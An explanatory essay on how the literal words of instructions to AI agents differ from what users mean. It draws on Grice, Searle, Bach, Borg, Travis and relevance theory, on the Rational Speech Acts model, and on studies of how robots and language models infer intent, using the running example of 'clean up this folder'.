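# What a user said and what they meant: literal and intended instructions to AI systems

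## What separates the words of an instruction from what its speaker meant

People give instructions to AI systems in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal for the recipient to work out. They usually want the recipient to do what they meant, which may be more than their words express, or less, or something else. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study this gap between words and meaning systematically, in human conversation. The gap matters for AI because many systems now act on instructions as well as answering questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, open, move and delete files, so if it misunderstands an instruction, it can delete files the user wanted to keep.

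Suppose a user points such an agent at a folder on their computer and types "Clean up this folder." The folder holds drafts of a report, some photographs, a spreadsheet and forty temporary files that a program left behind. The agent could take the user to be asking for any of three things:

- remove the temporary files and leave the rest alone
- sort the files into subfolders
- delete everything

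Deleting everything seems the least likely meaning, though someone about to return a work laptop might want that. The rules of English don't determine which meaning the speaker intended.

When people talk about "what the user said" or "what the user wanted", they tend to run together four things:

- The words are just the string the user typed.
- The literal content is what those words express by the rules of the language, with as little help from context as possible. Here it is roughly that the recipient is to make a certain folder clean or tidy.
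- The intended meaning is what the user wanted the agent to recognise as the request, say, to remove the temporary files. Philosophers call this speaker meaning.
- The purpose is the further result the user hopes for, whether or not they communicated it. Perhaps they need disk space to install an update.

### How the four come apart

Words and literal content differ because the same words can express different things. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice." Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell that the speaker is talking about a male person or animal who either can't shake off a bad trait or has part of his body stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, they also need to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and in which sense the speaker used the phrase. Similarly, "this folder" can refer to a different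 folder each time someone uses it. So even a minimal literal content depends partly on the situation. Minimalists think context adds very little beyond this, while contextualists think words express nothing definite enough to obey until context fills them in.

The literal content of an instruction can differ from its intended meaning. A user who types "Clean up this folder" but wants only the temporary files gone means something narrower than "make this folder tidy". Slips produce a cruder mismatch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* cites the baseball player Yogi Berra, who said that Texas has a lot of "electrical votes" when he meant "electoral votes". A user who types that instruction with the wrong window open similarly says something they didn't mean.

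The line between intended meaning and purpose comes from an earlier paper, *Meaning* (Grice, 1957). Grice considers a speaker who intends one effect on the audience and hopes it will lead to another. Only the first effect is part of what the speaker meant. If I tell a man something to get him to act, the action I hope for is not part of what my remark meant. Likewise, the user's wish for disk space is not part of what "Clean up this folder" meant, even if it is the only reason they typed it.

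A user can mean exactly what they say and still ask for something that defeats their purpose. Suppose a user's word processor has crashed, and they want it to open their report again. They type "Delete every file in this folder that ends in .tmp" and mean precisely that, but one of those files holds the only copy of the report's unsaved pages. An agent that understands the instruction perfectly and follows it will destroy those pages. To avoid this, it would need to know how the word processor stores unsaved pages and why the user asked.

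### Meaning something by an instruction

Grice proposes that a speaker means something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Causing a belief on purpose isn't enough. In one of his examples, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man intends the detective to form a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention.

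The proposal covers commands as well as statements. Grice imagines wanting a very greedy visitor to leave the room. He could throw a pound note out of the window, and the visitor would run after it, but this would communicate nothing, because it would work even if the visitor didn't see what Grice intended. Pointing to the door, however, depends on the visitor seeing that intention. Grice draws the same contrast between a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way and one who stops it by waving. Similarly, a user could take away an AI agent's permission to delete files, or type "Don't delete anything." Both may prevent deletion, but only the typed message is an instruction and raises a question about what the user meant.

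According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice*, Grice first held that a speaker who gives an order intends the hearer to carry it out. From 1968 he held that the speaker intends the hearer to form the intention to carry it out, with the action itself as a further aim. Someone who says "Close the door" means that the hearer should close it. In both versions, meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, so a user can mean something by an instruction to a program, provided they expect the program to respond to what they intend.

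The recipient of an instruction can't see the speaker's intention and has to infer it from evidence. Grice thinks we presume that speakers intend what their words normally convey, and that we need a good reason to think otherwise. Where more than one reading remains, we ask which would fit the speaker's evident purpose. Someone who calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, doesn't want a bicycle pump. Purpose is often the best evidence of meaning, though it isn't part of the meaning. Sometimes we can ask the speaker, but Grice adds that in a few very difficult cases the speaker's answer is more a decision about how to take the words than a memory of what they meant. That could easily happen with the folder if the user had never considered whether "clean up" included deleting old drafts.

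### The cooperative principle and implicature

The 1975 paper explains how speakers manage to communicate things that their words don't express. Grice starts from the observation that conversation is usually a joint activity with some shared purpose or direction. Each participant expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at the stage the conversation has reached. He calls this the cooperative principle, and he groups the more specific expectations, which he calls maxims, under four headings:

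| Heading | What hearers expect of a speaker |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe false, nothing you lack evidence for |
| Relation | Be relevant |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly |

Grice wrote the maxims as if the point of talking were to exchange information. He says this is too narrow and that the scheme needs to cover directing what other people do. He also thinks similar expectations govern practical help. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I am mixing a cake, I don't expect you to hand me an oven cloth yet, though I may want one later.

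In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a car that obviously won't move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply doesn't state that the garage is open or that it has petrol to sell. But the passer-by seems to be cooperating, and the remark would be irrelevant if they thought the garage was shut. They know the driver can see this, and they have done nothing to stop the driver drawing the conclusion. The driver can therefore infer that the passer-by means that the garage is open, or at least that it may be. Grice calls what a speaker communicates in this way an implicature.

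A speaker can also take back an implicature without contradicting themselves. The passer-by could add "but I don't know whether it is open", whereas adding "but there is no garage round the corner" would contradict what they had just said. This test, called cancellability, roughly separates what a speaker implied from what their words committed them to.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on implicature points out, Grice defined the term only for statements. Orders and questions also convey unstated things in much the same way, so it is convenient to use the word for them too. "Clean up this folder" often suggests that the agent may delete some things. The user can withdraw that permission by adding "but delete nothing", and the instruction still makes sense, whereas adding those words to "Delete the temporary files" would make it contradict itself. Context can also remove the permission,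 as when user and agent both know that the folder is an archive from which nobody may remove anything.

The maxim of Quantity counts against the unlikely third reading. A user who wanted an empty folder could have written "Delete everything in this folder." If they are being as informative as the task requires, their vaguer phrase is some evidence that they want to keep most of the files. This evidence is not conclusive, since people type in a hurry.

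Some implicatures go with a form of words in most settings. "Some athletes smoke" ordinarily suggests that not all do, and "Delete some of the logs" would ordinarily suggest leaving others in place. Knowing the language helps a lot in recognizing these. Others depend on the particular occasion, such as the suggestion that this user's mess consists of temporary files. In Grice's account, a hearer works such things out from the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge. He also requires that both parties have all of this available, and that both know or assume that they do. Two people standing beside a car easily meet that condition, but a user and an agent may not. For example, the agent may have just read a list of every file in the folder, while the user has forgotten what half of them are.

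### Requests in the form of a question

"Can you open the file?" is grammatically a question about ability. Said to a colleague, it is nearly always a request, and answering "Yes" without opening the file would not be enough. In *Indirect speech acts*, the American philosopher John Searle (1979) contrasts such cases with the simplest kind of meaning, in which a speaker means exactly and literally what they say. In an indirect request, the speaker means what they say and something more. A summary of Searle's analysis from the publisher John Benjamins explains why a question about ability can work as a request. To request something sensibly, a speaker has to assume that the hearer is able to do it, so asking about that ability points towards the request.

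A small change of wording can make it clear whether a speaker is asking a question or making a request. In *Indirect Speech Acts*, Ruytenbeek reports the linguist Jerrold Sadock's observation that "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request, because "please" in that position doesn't fit a real question about ability. A speaker can also make the same request without mentioning the window, by saying "It's cold in here."

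"Can you open the file?" is more likely to be a literal question when put to an AI agent than to a colleague, because users often do not know which file formats an agent can read or which folders it can access. Mistaking this question for a request rarely does harm, since the agent only opens a file. But if a user asks "Can you delete the backups?" to find out whether the agent is able to, and the agent deletes them, the user may be unable to recover them.

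### What the system receives

Grice's hearer can use the speaker's face and voice, and the street corner where they are talking, to work out what the speaker means. A chat model has only its input, which is text, sometimes with images or sound. The user's latest message is only part of the input. The operator, the business or developer that has built a product on the model, usually adds instructions that the user may never see. The input can also include earlier turns of the conversation, stored notes from previous conversations, and the output of tools, such as a list of the files in a folder.

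Labels mark where each piece of text came from. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a message format called harmony, in which the labels are system, developer, user, assistant (for the model's own messages) and tool. When instructions conflict, the model prioritizes them in that order. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains a fuller set of rules, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. These rules deal with which instructions apply, and the October 2026 revision deals more directly with what an instruction means. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model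 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives as the reason that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive.

The other text an agent receives can change how it should interpret "Clean up this folder". The operator might have forbidden deleting photographs. Ten minutes earlier, the user might have complained that the disk was full, which favours removing files over sorting them. The list of files might include a note reading "delete everything in here", left by a former colleague for somebody else. The colleague meant something by the note, but the user didn't write it and may not know it exists. The labels on text don't always show whether the user meant it as an instruction. In 2024, OpenAI described the user label as covering input from end users but also as "a catch-all for data", so text with that label may not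 be an instruction from the user.

### Two reasons for asking what the user meant

People have two reasons to ask what a user meant. They may want to decide what the system should do, or who is responsible for the result.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on implicature shows how what a speaker says can differ from what she means, even between two people. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan now has reason to think she isn't going. It hardly matters for his plans that she only implied this, but it matters a good deal for judging Barb. If she knows that she doesn't have to work, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows she is going to the party anyway, she may have misled Alan, but she hasn't lied.

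Before the agent deletes anything in the folder, it can hedge by asking the user or by moving the files to a bin from which the user can recover them. If it instead deletes everything and the photographs are lost, somebody may have to decide whether the fault lies with the user who chose a loose phrase, the operator who gave the agent the power to delete, or the company that trained the model. Evidence that was good enough for guessing what the user wanted may not be enough to assign blame. If the user had grumbled that morning that they never wanted to see those files again, the agent had some reason to think they wanted the folder emptied, but it is much less clear that they ordered it. Some speakers rely on this difference and only hint at an order so that they can deny it later.

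## The view that an instruction has two contents, one literal and one intended

Speakers who hint at an order and later deny it rely on a difference between what they said and what they meant. The simplest account of that difference is that every instruction has two contents. The words and grammar, along with a little context, determine the literal content, and the speaker's intentions determine the intended content. The recipient works out the literal content and uses it, with whatever else they know, to infer the intended content. If this is right, we should be able to state what the user literally asked for in any instruction to an AI system, and then ask separately whether they wanted that.

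### How strictly to take "what the speaker said"

Grice's term for roughly the literal content was "what is said". He held that it must correspond to the elements of the sentence, their order and their grammar. He also held that a person says something only if they mean it, so someone being ironic merely makes as if to say something. The philosopher Kent Bach accepts the first condition but rejects the second. In *Conversational Impliciture* (1994), he points out that people can say things without meaning them, for example when they translate, rehearse a speech or make a slip of the tongue. So the speaker is not the final authority on what they said. Bach's view suits instructions to machines fairly well, since users sometimes type them in the wrong window.

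Bach also holds that speakers say only the parts of their message that correspond to something in the sentence. In his example, a boy is crying over a cut finger and his mother tells him, "You're not going to die." She means that he won't die from this cut, but strictly she said that he isn't going to die at all. Bach calls the enriched message an impliciture, because it is implicit in what she said. He distinguishes it from Grice's implicatures, which are further messages. Both belong to the intended meaning. A user who types "Email everyone about the meeting" probably means everyone on the team, which is an impliciture, and may also be suggesting that the agent needn't show them a draft first, which is an implicature.

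On Bach's strict view, some grammatical sentences don't express a complete thought. "Steel isn't strong enough" can't be true or false until someone specifies what the steel has to be strong enough for. Minimalists disagree. They include the British philosopher Emma Borg, and Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, who defended the view in a 2005 book. In *Explanatory roles for minimal content*, Borg (2017) defines minimalism as the view that every well-formed declarative sentence has a content that can be true or false, and that this content comes from the sentence's words and structure alone, once context has settled such things as who "I" refers to.

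A minimalist might say that "Tipper is ready" means that Tipper is ready for something or other. Bach replies that nobody could use the sentence to mean that. The minimalist reading looks even odder with commands, because "Finish" would mean "finish something or other", and an agent could comply by finishing any job it chose. Bach's view suggests that the agent has nothing definite to obey until it knows which job. But both sides agree that the recipient gets something fixed from the words to start from, and little more is needed to argue that an instruction has two contents.

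### Evidence for a literal content

One argument for this view is that users can cancel what context adds to an instruction. If a user adds "but delete nothing" to "Clean up this folder", a request to make the folder tidy remains. *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes* (2010) uses this point against the philosophers Robyn Carston and François Recanati, who count some contextual additions as part of what a speaker says. Because they accept that speakers can cancel these additions, they must also accept that the sentence has a content without them. The argument shows that some content remains after cancellation, but not that this content is complete. If a user types "Finish", then adds "but I don't mean the report", the agent may be left with nothing to do.

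Another argument comes from how people report each other's words. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* places saying between uttering a sentence, which we report by quoting it, and asserting something, which we report with "she stated that". We report saying with "she said that". Bach uses such reports as evidence, since "She said that Tipper is ready" is strictly accurate even if the reporter has no idea what Tipper is ready for. Similarly, an assistant could truthfully report, "She told me to email everyone," without specifying who everyone was.

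Everyday reports are often much looser than this. In one of Borg's examples, A asks whether B can come to a rehearsal and B answers, "I've got a meeting." It can be acceptable to report that B said she couldn't come. Bach answers that people can tell the difference when they attend to it. He thinks many people would deny that "I haven't eaten" and "I haven't eaten dinner today" say the same thing if asked to compare them. That may well be true, but he gives no data. The argument also seems to need a strict standard of reporting, and someone who doubts that there is a literal content could doubt that standard too.

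The most persuasive argument, at least for instructions, is that people can understand a sentence without knowing who produced it. Suppose you find a printed page that reads "Delete every file in this folder that ends in .tmp." You don't know who wrote it, which folder they meant or why they wanted the files gone, but you still know a good deal about how to obey it. Agents are often in this position because they read files and web pages written by strangers. Bach (2001), in *You don't say?*, argues that any account of how hearers work out a speaker's intention needs an input that the language itself determines. Borg adds that speakers stick closest to literal content when later readers may not know the context, as in some written texts and in court.

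Borg also cites experiments with children, who are more likely than adults to accept "some" where "all" would be true. In a study of Hebrew speakers, five-year-olds agreed with adults about literal meaning, but even nine-year-olds were almost as likely to accept as to reject a sentence like "Big Bird is wearing a scarf or a hat" when he was wearing both. If children master one kind of content years before the other, the two are probably distinct. However, these experiments mostly use words like "and", "or" and "some", whose literal meanings are unusually precise, so they provide less evidence about a phrase like "clean up".

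### What counts as obeying

Most of this work is about statements. Borg's definition covers declarative sentences only, and Bach sets other kinds aside, saying they would bring some minor complications. Many philosophers identify the literal content of a statement with the conditions under which it would be true. A command can't be true, but it has compliance conditions, which are what has to happen for someone to have obeyed it. The recipient of "Close the door" complies if they close the door, just as "You will close the door" is true if they do.

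In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described a puzzle about this approach. In ordinary logic, a statement entails any statement that adds an alternative to it. If it is true that you will post the letter, it is also true that you will post it or burn it. If commands work the same way, "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it." Someone who burns the letter complies with the second command but has not obeyed the first.

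The entailment runs in only one direction, so there is no contradiction. Anyone who posts the letter complies with both commands, while someone who burns it complies only with the weaker one. The inference seems absurd because "Post the letter or burn it" normally offers a choice that the original command didn't. A defender of two contents can treat this offer as an implicature and leave the compliance conditions unchanged. Other philosophers think that offering a choice is part of what "or" means in a command. If they are right, replacing truth with compliance isn't enough to give us a logic of commands.

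An agent could make a similar mistake when it checks its own work. Suppose a user types "Move the photographs to the backup drive." The agent might check that it has succeeded by confirming that the photographs are no longer in their original folder, but deleting them would also pass that check. Obeying an instruction makes everything that follows from it true, but an agent can make one of those things true without obeying the instruction.

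Compliance conditions can also be very broad. An agent that acted on any of the three readings of "Clean up this folder" would comply with its literal content. To choose between them, the agent needs a way to get from the literal content to the intended meaning.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice explains in words how a hearer makes that step. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned the idea into a calculation, which became known as the Rational Speech Acts model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers:

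- A literal listener knows only what the words literally mean. It rules out the readings that don't fit and divides its belief among the rest.
- A speaker has a particular reading in mind and chooses words by imagining how the literal listener would take them. The speaker favours words that make the right reading likely and that cost little effort.
- A pragmatic listener hears the words and asks which reading would have led that speaker to choose them.

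Here *r* is a reading and *w* is the words. The function fit(*w*, *r*) is 1 if the words literally fit the reading and 0 if they don't. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the weights on each line must still be scaled to add up to 1.

- Literal listener: L₀(*r* | *w*) ∝ prior(*r*) × fit(*w*, *r*)
- Speaker: S(*w* | *r*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*r* | *w*) − cost(*w*)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(*r* | *w*) ∝ prior(*r*) × S(*w* | *r*)

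The prior is how likely each reading was before anyone spoke. The number α, called the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the speaker picks the best words. When α is 1 and no phrase carries a penalty, the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would get the right reading from it.

In the folder example, suppose the user has only three phrases available. "Clean up" fits all three readings, "sort" fits only sorting, and "empty" fits only deleting everything. If the readings have equal prior probabilities, the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3 on hearing "clean up". On hearing "sort" or "empty", it gives the one reading that fits a probability of 1.

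A speaker who wants the files sorted can say "clean up" or "sort". The literal listener has a 1/3 chance of interpreting "clean up" correctly and is certain to interpret "sort" correctly, so the speaker is three times as likely to choose "sort", with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The same probabilities apply to "empty" and "clean up" when the speaker wants everything deleted. A speaker who wants only the temporary files removed will say "clean up", because it is the only phrase that fits.

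| What the speaker wants | Chance of "clean up" | Chance of "sort" | Chance of "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the temporary files | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort into subfolders | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Delete everything | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "clean up", it uses the weights in that column, which are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 3/2, and dividing each by that total gives a probability of 2/3 for removing the temporary files and 1/6 for each of the others. The literal content alone couldn't separate the three readings, so the listener also considers what the user could have typed instead.

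The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If α is 2, the first reading rises to 5/6. If the user is about to return a work laptop, the agent might start out 80% confident that they want everything deleted and split the rest equally between the other two readings. It would end up about 77% confident in deletion, because the prior outweighs the evidence from the wording. The answer also depends on which phrases are listed, since a real user could have typed "delete the temporary files". If we add that phrase with no penalty for its length, all three readings go back to 1/3. If the extra typing cuts the phrase's weight to a third, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The original 2/3 is therefore partly a result of leaving out a phrase that would have made the request clear.

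The model fits the two-content view well because it needs a literal meaning for each phrase to start from. But that isn't independent evidence for the view, since whoever builds the model writes those meanings in. The basic version also relies too much on literal content. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that it gives zero probability to any reading the words literally exclude. If someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the only reading left is that they like blizzards. "Email everyone" has the same problem if "everyone" literally means everyone there is. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues avoid this by letting the listener consider that the speaker may be using irony or exaggeration, each with its own rule for which meanings fit the words.

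### When the listener is wrong about the speaker

The 2/3 also depends on the user having chosen "clean up" with the listener in mind. Some users probably type "clean up" no matter what they want done to a folder. With these users, the agent can't infer anything from the absence of "sort" and should keep the probability of each reading at 1/3. If it wrongly assumes that they chose their words carefully, it will be overconfident.

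Robotics researchers have studied a version of this problem in which people communicate by their actions. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argued that robots should use detailed models of human cognition to infer what their users want. Such a model can account for the fact that people who know a robot is learning from them may act to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the robot assumes this and is wrong. Their "literal" human just pursues the goal, while their "pedagogic" human acts to show the robot what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes it is watching.

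In one illustration, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but doesn't know about grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching it. If grass were fine, a teacher would have walked on it to show this, so the robot concludes that grass is forbidden. A literal robot assumes that someone who didn't mind grass would still take the pavement half the time, so, starting from even odds, it becomes only two-thirds confident that grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking to their destination, the pedagogic robot has wrongly concluded that grass is forbidden.

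Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is never the less costly one. The result holds for any task in which human and robot share the same payoff, and the proof takes three steps:

1. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for them.
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human, because teaching is by definition an improvement on not teaching.
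3. A literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for them.

Put together, a literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

They then tested this on data from 60 online participants, who had moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a penalty, and the robot had to infer which of the eight possible sets of rules applied from a participant's path. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with non-teaching participants did significantly worse than the literal robot with teaching participants. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than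 the pedagogic robot when participants were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people vary, since the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were meant to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

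Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers what the person wants but reads less into the choice of signal, so their work is not an argument for doing exactly what the words say. In the folder example, the agent would make little of the user not typing "sort", so it would stay less certain and have more reason to ask. It is an open question whether the experimental result carries over from paths on a grid to typed instructions. The proof does carry over, provided that the user and agent want the same outcome and that choosing words carefully helps.

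### Two speakers in a block-building game

If literal content and inference are distinct, a recipient should be able to stop trusting one while still trusting the other. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three language models released in 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had to build structures from coloured blocks, following written instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, of which eight were complete and 12 left out a colour or a number, as in "Stack two blocks on top of the leftmost block."

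The natural inference is that the new blocks should match the ones just built. This inference was always right for Pia, but it was right for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the models saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so they could learn that Lisa's words were reliable but inferences from them were not.

In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On complete instructions, they averaged above 3.85 with either speaker. On incomplete ones, they were less confident with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. So at least two of the models were less confident in what they inferred from Lisa's instructions, but no less confident in what she spelled out.

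The second experiment replaced the ratings with a choice. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking one question deducted 5. Asking therefore earns 5 points, assuming the model builds correctly once it has the answer. Guessing earns more on average only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. The better strategy is therefore to guess with Pia and, after some experience, to ask Lisa.

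| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every gap, regardless of who was speaking. Based on these figures, GPT-5.1 would have scored roughly 184 points in total, Gemini 166 and Claude 225. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points by asking questions that it finished behind. A player who built everything correctly, asked Lisa about every gap and never asked Pia would have scored 340.

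People seem to have been more discriminating. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the participants asked at least one question, and those participants asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison is rough because participants lost no points for asking and got no answers.

The confidence ratings are some evidence that models distinguish literal content from inference. But a model could produce the same ratings by associating Lisa's shorter instructions with a tendency to go wrong, without representing what she literally said. The models' later responses fit this simpler explanation, because they criticized Lisa for leaving out more information than Pia when both had left out the same amount. The instructions were also very uniform, while real users leave things out in more varied ways.

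### Is literal content too thin to use?

Critics of minimalism argue that even if minimal contents exist, nobody needs them. When someone says "There is nothing to eat", speaker and hearer both think about what the speaker might want to eat in the kitchen, not about the absence of food everywhere. Instructions seem to make the problem worse. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cook who asks for "the knife", and a helper who must work out from the cooking whether to pass a bread knife, a butter knife or a steak knife. The literal content of "Clean up this folder" allows the agent to delete the photographs, so an agent that acted on that content alone would be dangerous. If the agent acts on the intended meaning instead, it seems to have no further use for the literal content.

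Minimalists reply in part that literal content was never supposed to guide action by itself. In the Rational Speech Acts model it is only the first of three layers, but the other two depend on it. Borg puts more weight on its role in assigning responsibility. She argues that we sometimes hold speakers responsible for exactly what their words express, which she calls strict liability. At other times we hold them responsible, to varying degrees, for what they conveyed, which she calls conversational liability.

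*What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?* (Borg, 2024) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The train leaves at 11am." If you tell a friend this to explain why you can't have lunch, it hardly matters if the train actually leaves at 10:56. But if a railway employee tells you this over the phone and you miss the train, you have good reason to complain. Borg also cites a 2015 experiment by Sternau and colleagues on what people think a speaker is committed to and what the speaker could deny. Participants distinguished the bare meaning of a sentence from both its enriched meaning and its implicatures.

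Her legal examples are more mixed. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had tried to trade a gun for drugs, and the law added five years for anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the statute's wording didn't require him to use the gun as a weapon. That looks like an appeal to minimal content. But she also cites an 1836 English case in which the court quashed the conviction of a man who had bitten off someone's nose. The offence was to "stab, cut or wound", and the court held that this required an instrument. In ordinary English a bite like that surely wounds, so the court seems to have added a requirement to the words.

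The most serious of her cases depended on the meaning of a command. During a break-in in England, a policeman asked the 16-year-old Christopher Craig to hand over his gun. Craig's accomplice, Derek Bentley, allegedly shouted, "Let him have it, Chris." Craig shot and wounded the policeman, and soon afterwards shot another officer dead. The prosecution took Bentley's words to mean "Shoot him." Bentley's lawyers denied that he had said them, but argued that if he had, he was telling Craig to give the policeman the gun. Bentley was hanged in 1953, and a court overturned his conviction in 1998.

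The defence's reading is the more literal one, and it clearly mattered that the words allowed it. But that doesn't settle whether Bentley should have answered for the literal content or for what he conveyed. Borg accepts that the conditions for applying each kind of liability are complicated and hard to state. The same question comes up with AI agents. If a company's written policy requires an agent to delete records after exactly 30 days, it seems reasonable to hold the company to its words, much as we would the railway employee. A hurried "Clean up this folder" is closer to the chat about lunch. We need something other than the literal content to decide which standard to apply.

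## The view that no instruction can be followed literally without interpretation

People who think an instruction has both a literal and an intended content agree that its words give the recipient a fixed starting point. Contextualists reply that a recipient couldn't yet obey this starting point, because a sentence gets definite conditions of truth or obedience only when someone uses it in a particular setting. They conclude that a recipient who refused to interpret an instruction would have nothing to carry out.

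### Searle's background assumptions

Searle makes this case in *Literal meaning*, first published in 1978. He accepts that sentences have literal meanings, but argues that those meanings apply to the world only against background assumptions. One of his examples is an order for a hamburger. If the waiter brings a hamburger sealed in a block of plastic, the customer hasn't got what they ordered, though they never mentioned plastic. In a later version, the customer orders steak and fried potatoes, and takes for granted that the steak won't arrive encased in concrete or be stuffed into their pockets.

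Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, explains why a customer who orders a steak does not merely imply that it should not be served in concrete. Someone who implies something says one thing and means something else, or something more. The customer is speaking literally, and a waiter who serves steak in concrete has failed to carry out the order itself.

Searle also compares "cut the grass" with "cut the cake". You don't obey the first order by stabbing the lawn with a knife, or the second by running over the cake with a lawnmower. Searle denies that "cut" is ambiguous and attributes the difference to our knowledge of what people do with lawns and cakes. If that knowledge changed, the order would change too. At a firm that sold strips of turf for instant lawns, "cut the grass" might well mean "slice it". Without such knowledge, we can understand every word of an order and still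 not know how to follow it. Searle says he wouldn't know what to do if somebody told him to cut the sand.

Searle thinks we can't spell out all the assumptions behind an instruction, because there is no definite number of them and each clause we add relies on further assumptions. A user might expand "Clean up this folder" to "Delete the files in this folder that nobody needs", but the agent would then have to know whose needs count and what the files might be needed for. As Recanati puts it, we can make any one assumption explicit, but never all of them at once. So a user can rule out any misreading they think of, which is often worth doing, but they can't rule out every misreading in advance.

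### Painted leaves

The American philosopher Charles Travis makes a similar argument about simple descriptions. In his best-known example, Pia paints the reddish-brown leaves of her Japanese maple green. In one version, a friend making stage decorations asks whether she has any green leaves, and Pia says, "Yes, the leaves on my tree are green." Another friend, studying the chemistry of green leaves, asks the same question and gets the same answer. Travis judges that Pia tells the first friend the truth and the second something false, although neither the leaves nor the meanings of her words have changed.

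That judgement may not be reliable. Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, points out that Travis's original sentences weren't quite the same, since one contained the word "now". Travis also told his readers which answers were right, and such commentary can strongly affect people's answers. When Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla tested an example from another philosopher, J. L. Austin, reversing the commentary reversed people's answers, and people who saw no commentary didn't side with Austin.

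Hansen and Chemla therefore rewrote several of Travis's examples with matching wording, removed his commentary and put them in random order. Participants still tended to agree with him about colours, even on the first example of each kind they saw. This is good evidence that ordinary readers share Travis's judgements, though it doesn't show why. Kennedy and McNally (2010) argue that colour adjectives are ambiguous, and that this ambiguity lets ordinary theories of meaning account for the leaves.

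The same thing happens with instructions. Suppose a user types "Delete the empty folders", and one folder contains only a hidden settings file. If the user wants less clutter on the screen, it seems natural to count that folder as empty. If they are preparing to move a program to a new computer and want to keep everything it uses, the folder isn't empty, though the word "empty" is used literally in both cases.

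### Context in what a speaker explicitly says

In the 1980s Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed relevance theory, which holds that hearers understand a speaker by looking for an interpretation informative enough to be worth the effort of working it out. On this theory, the words of a sentence encode only an incomplete meaning. The hearer completes it by deciding what the speaker is referring to, choosing between the senses of ambiguous words and filling in whatever else is missing. Sperber and Wilson call the result an explicature, something the speaker communicates explicitly, as opposed to an implicature. Carston developed the idea further.

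Bach would describe many of the same additions as implicit in what the speaker said, so part of this dispute is about what counts as "said". But there is an argument that such additions are explicit. Given the instruction "If everyone has replied, book the room," the agent has to read "everyone" as "everyone we invited" to know when to book, so the restriction is part of the condition the user set. Relevance theorists take this as a mark of explicatures, since they think implicatures normally can't be embedded in an "if" clause like this. Not everybody accepts the test, but it fits this instruction well, because an agent that waited for everyone in the world to reply would never book the room.

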